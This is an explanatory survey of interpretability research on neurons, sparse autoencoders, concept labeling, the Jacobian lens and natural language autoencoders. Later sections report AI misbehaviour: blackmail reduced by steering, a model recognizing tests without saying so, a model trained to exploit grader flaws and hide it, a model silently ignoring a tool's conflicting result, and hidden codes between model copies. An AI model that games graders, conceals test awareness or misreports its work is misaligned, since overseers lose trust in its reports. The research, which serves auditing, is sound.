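*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, followed in November with more detailed measurements. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts* model, in which layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, so an investigator can ignore most of these neurons for any given token.

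The team then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description can pass it while being too broad. If a neuron fires only for Colorado, the description "western American states" would still separate its passages from most random ones.

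In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its output with values that a model had simulated for each token from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73 percent of the damage that the procedure could undo. For example, if switching a neuron off raised the error by 0.010 and the best possible replacement lowered it by 0.008, the simulated values would lower it by about 0.0058. The agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions are at least partly right about new inputs.

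Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic the same month, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of only what makes them fire. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

contribution = activation × fixed vector

Using a tool called the J-lens to put these vectors into words, the researchers found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses neurons to help an auditor find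 hidden behaviors in retrained models.

### What counts as one job

Shone and Dunlap's own example shows how much these percentages depend on the method of counting. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated functions if we classify it by the texts that activate it, but only one, making the word "John" more likely, if we classify it by its effect on the output. An automated description of those texts doesn't mention the name.

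Counting by output seems right for predicting what the model will write, but a neuron with a single effect on the output doesn't necessarily carry a single concept. The neuron doesn't distinguish the evangelist from the software, so it can't by itself be the model's concept of either, and some other part of the network has to separate them.

Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect cases close to those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who has only the final list of texts, and didn't watch the neuron during training, sees a spelling pattern and a phrase about home improvement rather than one pattern that spread.

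The cutoff for weak activations also matters. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a strict cutoff makes its job look narrower. Cammarata's headline figure would rise from 90 to about 97 percent if two related jobs counted as one. Cammarata plays down the score, having included it because early readers wanted at least a rough number. Tigges and colleagues agree that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what counts as a single concept, though they found some neurons that they call genuinely polysemantic. They also describe a neuron for Colorado that on rare occasions responds to tornadoes. This could count as two jobs, or as one if the neuron turned out to be responding to the ending the two words share.

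Whether a description predicts a neuron's firing is a better test of it than how many concepts it lists. "Cat faces, cat legs or the fronts of cars" is a good description of the famous neuron if it predicts when the neuron fires on new pictures. But the developer can't tell from the firing alone which of these is present. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions did well on strong activations, roughly the top 3 percent and the bottom 3 percent of a neuron's range, where neurons also have most of their influence. The evidence is thinner for the rest of the range.

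### Objections to the clean picture

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found in one model holds across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. They measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total, because they have so many more. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models grew.

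| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each of them had only one job. But it does limit how useful such neurons are, because reading their descriptions at one second each would take nearly 80 hours for a single token.

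The same post suggests that neurons in a mixture of experts may look selective partly because the router sends each expert only similar tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

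Another concern is which text the descriptions are tested on. The post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) raises the question of how well they would work on gibberish, jailbreak attempts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Developers want to understand a model's concepts largely to anticipate unusual situations, where a description that works on typical text may fail.

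Not everyone at Anthropic has gone back to neurons. In August, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treated neurons as polysemantic units that contribute to several features, depending on the context. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise and partly because the residual stream needs more compression.

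That division fits the way these models work. In Soofi S, the German and English model, everything one layer passes to the next has to fit into 2,688 numbers. The neurons are also natural units, which the residual stream lacks. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons together would change what the network computes. In the residual stream, one could rotate every vector, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs. Two teams studying the neurons of one model are therefore looking at the same units, even if they describe them differently, while teams studying its residual stream first have to find the units and may find different ones.

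### Features that change with the random start

Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Features come in no particular order, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature of one autoencoder with a feature of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

The measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner feature, each with a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This threshold would be loose in three dimensions, but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they would rarely meet it.

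On a layer of the small model Pythia-160M, 42 percent of about 32,000 features were shared between autoencoders. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of 131,000 features were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Only some of the unshared features were hard to interpret. One of the clearer ones responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would fire. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words. An investigator who had trained only that autoencoder, which started from different random numbers, would have had no feature for those country names. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a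 "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and found a more orderly picture. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, each with 16,384 features of which 64 could be active at a time. For each feature they calculated

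reappearance rate = other autoencoders with a matching feature / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. 52 percent of features were *stable* (a rate of at least 0.95), and about 10 percent were *unstable* (at most 0.05). Overlap was much higher than the 30 percent for Llama, probably in part because the dictionary is smaller. Paulo and Belrose had also found that overlap falls as the number of features grows.

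The reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Removing unstable ones hardly affected either, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their firing less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things. Automatic descriptions of them contained the word "substring" 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features. With more training, the unstable share leveled off at about 8 percent and stayed there even with 10 billion tokens.

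The design of the autoencoder makes a large difference:

| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays a price for active features | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Keeps the largest 32 | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Keeps the largest 64 | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Keeps the largest 80 | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

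The type with a penalty finds nearly the same features on every run, but it reconstructs the activations less well, so its reproducible list leaves out more of what is in them. Reproducibility doesn't guarantee that the features are right, since a method with a built-in bias could return the same wrong ones every time. Reproducibility is still a useful check, because on a GPT-2 with random weights the stable features largely disappeared, while automatic descriptions could still score well.

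Gerasimov and colleagues found a plausible reason for the instability. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of the space. To see how this can happen, they generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every random start, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred axes, and with 20 directions crowded into it, an autoencoder can divide it in many ways that fit about equally well. The team doesn't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

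A good reconstruction can hide these differences. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were enough to get close to the reference in reconstruction, but only 2 percent of the features matched under Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent matched. In one pair that the algorithm had matched with middling similarity, the small autoencoder's feature responded to medical topics and the reference's to mathematical expressions and code, a difference that the usual quality scores would not have revealed.

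### When data can settle the list

These experiments leave open whether better training would make the lists agree, but in some cases no amount of data would. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations and ask when the activations are enough to *identify* them. Concepts are identified when the activations rule out every other set of concepts, apart from trivial changes such as new names.

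Their simplest example needs only arithmetic. Suppose an activation is low half of the time and high half of the time. One explanation is that concept A is present in 3/4 of the inputs and concept B in the other 1/4. A produces a low activation 2/3 of the time and a high one otherwise, while B always produces a high one. The totals are then

low: 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

high: 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2

The other explanation is that concept C is present half of the time and always produces a low activation, and concept D is present the other half and always produces a high one. Both explanations fit perfectly however many inputs a researcher collects. But for an individual input with a high activation, A and B are equally likely under the first explanation, whereas the concept is certain to be D under the second.

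The data alone can't determine a single list of concepts, so assumptions are needed. Squires and Ravikumar work out which alternative explanations are consistent with an assumption about how often concepts occur, and which are consistent with an assumption about how concepts produce activations. If only trivial alternatives are consistent with both, the list is unique. Sparsity is an assumption of this kind, and a sparse autoencoder builds it in without testing whether it is true of the model. Sparsity isn't always enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method of this type can reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless it adds further assumptions. For example, if every contract in the data contained "hereby" and no other text did, the activations would give no reason to prefer separate features for contracts and "hereby" over a single feature.

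In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best argument that there is one right list. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions, or features, from a fixed dictionary, and that the features occur in enough different combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features at a time. Any dictionary with fewer features in total needs at least 2*K* of them for some inputs.

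They explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a second word for "no sidewalk". That is no shorter than having separate words from the start. Efficient vocabularies therefore tend toward the same words.

The theorem doesn't show that real models meet its assumptions, so Peng and colleagues tested its predictions. If atomic features exist, small autoencoders should find the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should keep those and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a match in every larger one. Between autoencoders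 trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of the features matched. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the figure was at most 15 percent.

Larger dictionaries also separated some concepts that smaller ones had combined. A feature in one small autoencoder responded both to mathematical transforms and to questions about the *Transformers* robots, while the largest autoencoder had a separate feature for each. Earlier work had found that broad features tend to split into narrow ones as dictionaries grow, which suggested that no single size was right. Peng and colleagues found that some broad features, such as one for words that begin with "a", faded at medium sizes and came back at large ones.

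This is evidence for a shared core, but 70 percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or roughly 2 percent of the largest dictionary. Common features were also more likely to match, as the theory predicts. This fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, where different runs agreed on the common, influential features and disagreed about rarer ones. A developer may worry about a concept that the model seldom uses but that matters when it does, and the lists agree least about such rare concepts.

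### Structure that a list leaves out

Even a unique list might have the wrong form. Adding up directions loses the order of the parts, so if a model represented "cats chase dogs" as

cats + chase + dogs

it would represent "dogs chase cats" in exactly the same way. One remedy is to have separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 10,000 nouns and 5 roles, that would take 50,000 features, and the model would have to learn each of them separately.

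McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks instead combine a vector for each word with a vector for its role, according to a fixed rule. To test this, they replaced a network's internal representations with ones calculated from such a rule, and the network behaved largely the same. They found this kind of structure in seven large language models. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Their method also worked for words in roles where it had never encountered them, which would be hard to explain if the model stored every combination as a separate feature.

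Other concepts may not fit on a single line. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites evidence that some quantities vary along curved surfaces inside language models and that some concepts take up several dimensions. A compass bearing of 359 degrees, for example, is almost the same direction as a bearing of 1 degree, but no straight scale can put them next to each other and keep the other bearings in order. An autoencoder designed to find lines would have to cut the circle of bearings into pieces, and different runs could easily cut it in different places.

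### What a non-unique list means for developers

Most of these problems don't affect claims about a single concept. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the "desperate" direction reduced blackmail. That result would hold even if no autoencoder ever produced a feature for desperation, because the experiment depended on one direction and its effects, not on a division of the whole space into features.

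Claims about the whole list are much weaker. The number in "this model has 131,000 concepts" mostly reflects the dictionary size the researchers chose. "This model has no concept of X, because none of its features match X" is riskier still, since another random start might have produced a matching feature. Developers can improve on a single run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several autoencoders, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to build a new autoencoder that reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. A team that did this could reasonably say that its features don't depend on luck, though it would have thrown away the rare features that only one run found.

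Two lists of concepts can differ without contradicting each other. If two runs divide the same plane into different sets of directions, both sets describe the same information. There is a clear answer about which set is the model's own only if later layers respond to particular directions in the plane, which researchers can test by steering along one direction at a time. If those layers respond equally to every direction, there may be no fact about which set is the model's, and the developers would be choosing the concepts themselves.

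## Putting a model's concepts into human words

Developers who find a neuron or direction that a network uses still have to decide what to call it. In the scene classifier that seemed to have learned about airplanes, the unit might have been responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. The label matters because it affects when people expect the unit to fire. Someone who thinks it detects airplanes will expect it to fire for a canvas biplane but not for a silver railway car, the opposite of what they would expect from a shiny-tube detector.

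Räz uses this case to argue that current ways of labeling concepts are unreliable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers identify a network's concepts through examples. They collect inputs that make a unit fire and look for what these have in common, or they supply the examples themselves, as in TCAV.
2. The examples are only part of a concept's extension, and other concepts share that part.
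3. Examples determine the meaning even less, because concepts with the same extension can differ in meaning.
4. So the examples leave several labels open, and a researcher who picks one goes beyond the evidence.

Three labels and three pictures are enough to see how this happens:

| Picture | "Airplane" | "Shiny tube with bars" | "Thing on an airfield" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner at an airport | Fires | Fires | Fires |
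| Canvas biplane in a museum | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Silver railway car | Silent | Fires | Silent |

One good picture of a biplane would do more to distinguish the three labels than a thousand pictures of airliners at airports, which would fit all three equally well.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem in 1960. A linguist is trying to learn an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist could write down "rabbit", but the word might also mean "animal" or "white thing".

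More examples can eliminate those two. If the speaker also says "gavagai" for a brown rabbit, the word doesn't mean "white thing", and if the speaker rejects it for a goat, it doesn't mean "animal". But *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) points out that Quine was more concerned with meanings that apply whenever "rabbit" does. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't distinguish these meanings. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but would first have to translate "the same", and could do so in a way that fits any of these meanings. Philosophers call this the *indeterminacy of reference*.

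*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers' attempts to work out what a model's states designate with the task of Quine's linguist. Räz likewise treats the shiny tube as a version of Quine's problem, but it is a milder one, because a silver railway car, which is a shiny tube but not an airplane, would distinguish the two labels. The strict equivalent would be a unit for undetached airplane parts. Developers can mostly ignore that possibility, because if two labels predict the same behavior for every input and after every change to the network, choosing the wrong one creates no false expectations. Choosing the wrong label is dangerous when the two labels' predictions match on everything a team has tested but differ on something it hasn't.

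### The best label on a fixed list

Automatic labeling adds another difficulty. People often compare several explanations and accept the best one as true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the comparison shows only that this explanation is better than the others. It may be the best of a *bad lot*, a set that doesn't include the true explanation.

*Network dissection*, the method by which Bau and colleagues found the airplane unit, is open to this objection. It takes the regions of a picture where a neuron responds most strongly and compares them with regions that an image segmentation program has outlined and labeled. A common measure of the match is

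match = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

Suppose the neuron's regions and the "airplane" regions each cover 100 squares of a grid and share 60 of them. Together they cover 140 squares, so the match is 60/140, or about 0.43. If "sky" scores 0.12 and "truck" scores 0.08, the neuron gets the label "airplane". "Shiny tube" might have scored 0.7, but the method can't test it because the segmentation program has no such category.

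The list makes the method automatic and gives each label a score. People can also inspect the regions without a list, but a person who looks at a patch of fuselage sees an airplane, so it is again unclear whether the right label is "airplane" or "shiny tube". *Feature visualization* generates an artificial picture that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible, so it doesn't need a set of examples. But somebody still has to interpret the picture, and its appearance depends on the settings researchers use to make it look natural.

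### Ruling out rival labels

Räz suggests two ways to reduce the problem. One is to combine methods with different weaknesses, since a result they agree on is more likely to be true. TCAV depends on the examples a user picks, and feature visualization depends on an optimization procedure, so they are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason. The other is to test the methods on synthetic data in which researchers have labeled parts and textures as well as whole objects. They can, for example, generate an image of an airplane with a dull wooden surface and see whether the unit still fires.

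Interventions can rule out further labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature that seemed to stand for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the first feature had stood for American geography in general, there would be no reason to expect the replacement to produce "Sacramento". That feature came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, but the changed answer came from Claude itself.

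The Dallas experiment doesn't distinguish the label "Texas" from the label "leads to Austin". To do so, researchers would have to ask the model other questions about Texas and see whether the intervention changes those answers too. Each intervention, like each new picture, rules out only the labels that predict a different result.

People face the same problem with one another and still communicate. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* shows that a learner can pick up a word with infinitely many possible meanings if some seem more plausible than others, and calculates how weak this ranking can be for learning to still work. Psychologists call such built-in preferences *inductive biases*. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that networks that learn to match images with labels must have some biases too.

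This reply works well for people because speakers and listeners rank meanings in similar ways. Both find a whole rabbit more interesting than a rabbit stage. A researcher and an image classifier may have much less in common. "Airplane" is the obvious label to someone who has flown in one, but a classifier that only needs to recognize hangars may do just as well with a concept of shiny tubes. *Concept Alignment* (2024) raises a similar doubt about whether taking part in a conversation is enough to grasp the concepts the other party has in mind. Plausibility can therefore help a researcher choose which label to test first, but a plausible label still needs testing.

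### Words from the model's own vocabulary

Researchers can also take the words from the model's own output vocabulary, as the *Jacobian lens* (J-lens) does. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), and Shone and Dunlap used it to describe what neurons contribute.

A small change to an activation in a middle layer affects the vectors in the final layer, and through them the words the model is likely to produce. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the change, so a table of slopes can describe it. This table is the *Jacobian*. Each entry gives how fast one number in the final vector rises as one number in the middle vector rises. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the table over a thousand prompts:

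*J* = average of (∂ final vector at position *t′* / ∂ middle vector at position *t*)

The position *t′* can be the same as *t* or any later one, so the average includes effects on words the model might produce further on. To read an activation *h*, they compute

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U × norm(*J* × *h*))

Multiplying by *J*, which is different for each layer, translates the activation into the format of the final layer, and *norm* rescales it. *W*_U is the table the model itself uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the most probable tokens.

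The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model ready to output from its effect in one particular prompt. For example, a direction might raise the score of "spider" by 2 in almost every context, and raise the score of "eight" by 3 only when the text asks about numbers of legs. If 1 prompt in 100 asks about legs, the average effect on "eight" is 0.03. The lens therefore labels the direction "spider", even though "eight" would rank first on the leg question alone.

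Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, applies the Jacobian lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out *J* and applies the output table directly to the middle layers. It produces tokens such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers shown, and "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25 the list shifts toward "legs" and "claws". The prompt never mentions spiders, so the readout suggests an intermediate step that the model hasn't written down.

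Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such steps affect the model's answer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and measured how far the activation extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions. Then they swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, a swap produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for Haiku 4.5.

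In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained a little of "eight", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another test helps with the difficulty left by the Dallas experiment. The researchers swapped the model's direction for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. A direction that only led to "Paris" would not have changed all three. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

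### What the lens leaves out

The model's vocabulary is also a fixed list, so van Fraassen's objection applies to it. The lens has one direction per token, and many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on a model through the text it reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. Similarly, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) stresses that the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge corresponds to one particular bridge rather than to "golden", "gate" or "bridge". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens by computing a direction for each of several candidate phrases and comparing it with the activation. This makes the list longer, but the right phrase still has to be among the candidates.

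A list of words also doesn't show how the words fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a true statement about spiders or from a correction of a false one. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and even in the middle layers some make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these unclear readouts come from errors in the averaging, concepts without a one-word name, or content they fail to recognize.

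The lens also finds only concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the activations that can be built by adding a few of the lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations but strongly influences what the model reports. When the researchers replaced the part of a concept's vector inside the J-space with the same part of another concept's vector, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the much larger part outside it.

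A passage in Spanish shows the division. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" therefore names something the model uses to answer questions about the language, while something else keeps its sentences in Spanish.

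A developer who relies on the lens can miss a quantity that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. They appeared only when the researchers asked a question that required the line length.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In a contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false alarms, and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them. That seems right for labels too, since a researcher who saw the readout "John" wouldn't know which John the model was representing.

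### Descriptions in full sentences

No single token can express "the user is probably a Russian speaker who is writing in English", but *natural language autoencoders* produce descriptions of this length. They work like sparse autoencoders, except that a short English text replaces the list of active features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic and described them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

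The method uses two modified copies of the model. The *verbalizer* gets a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one word's vector, and it writes four or five snippets of text about the activation. The *reconstructor* gets only this text and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, as it does for sparse autoencoders. The reconstructor is trained directly, using the gradient of this error. The verbalizer learns by trial and error because its words are drawn at random. Training makes the descriptions that led to good reconstructions more likely.

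This measure doesn't reward readable English. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore started both copies with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation, and penalized the verbalizer for moving far from its initial way of writing. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an account for general readers, reports that early descriptions were not insightful but became more informative during training.

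The usual score compares the reconstruction with a trivial guess:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If the trivial guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries alone.

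As training progressed, the descriptions improved on five tests in which the researchers could predict what an activation should contain. Some gains were modest, such as the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's rise from 83 to 86 percent on one test. The researchers also checked whether the two copies were passing information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor probably wasn't relying on odd details of wording.

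### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

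In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method that traces how features influence an answer supported this account.

The most important use was to look for signs that the model recognized a test without mentioning it. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each, and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5 percent of responses, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. With 50 descriptions per response, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000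 descriptions would flag about 5 percent of responses, so a low rate of flagged responses is weak evidence that the model recognized a test.

Because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should affect that belief. Steering the model toward a direction for being tested increased the number of flagged responses, and steering it away reduced the number. More realistic versions of the prompts led to no more flags than the originals. They conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness of a test but can't measure how strong it is.

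Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that the evidence shows a *belief*. A state that tracked artificial prompts, or the format of benchmark questions, could respond to the same changes. The false alarms support their doubt. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions seem to have picked up evaluations as a topic, at least in those sessions.

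Another experiment had firmer ground truth because researchers had deliberately trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it and to hide this. The team gave the model to auditing agents. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of its behavior without access to its training data, but agents with sparse autoencoders didn't reliably do so. The descriptions depended heavily on the choice of layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned the grading system, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular quirks.

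### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain invented details. One description of a text about Korean history named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical work that didn't appear in the text. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions improved.

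These results all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. People use the method to learn what the model is doing with the text, and claims about that are much harder to check.

Šekrst and Geld explain why reconstructing an activation from its description can't verify that the description is true. In the description "this state responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news", the first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score. The reconstructor needs a description that picks out the activation, and a false description can do that, just as someone can find the right guest at a party from "the man drinking champagne" even if his glass contains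 water.

They make a similar point with two descriptions of Texas. "The state where Dallas is" helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, while "the Lone Star State" refers to the same state but doesn't help explain that step. If a reconstructor recovers only the reference to Texas, both descriptions get the same score. They have the same extension but different meanings, and training on reconstruction does little to capture that difference.

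Measurements on a smaller model suggest that the gap is wide in practice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims, although the reconstructions were good overall, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true figure is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Many of the details may also have been missing from the activations, since a probe recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the general topic.

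Dingeto used artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct content was known exactly, and found that the two copies developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might write "lamp" whenever the story contained a key, and the reconstructor would learn to read "lamp" as "key". Such false wording appeared in all five runs with standard training, and a separately trained reconstructor mostly failed to use it. This makes Anthropic's tests for hidden codes less reassuring, because a paraphrase or a French translation would still refer to a lamp. Testing the Claude autoencoders with a separately trained reconstructor would be more informative.

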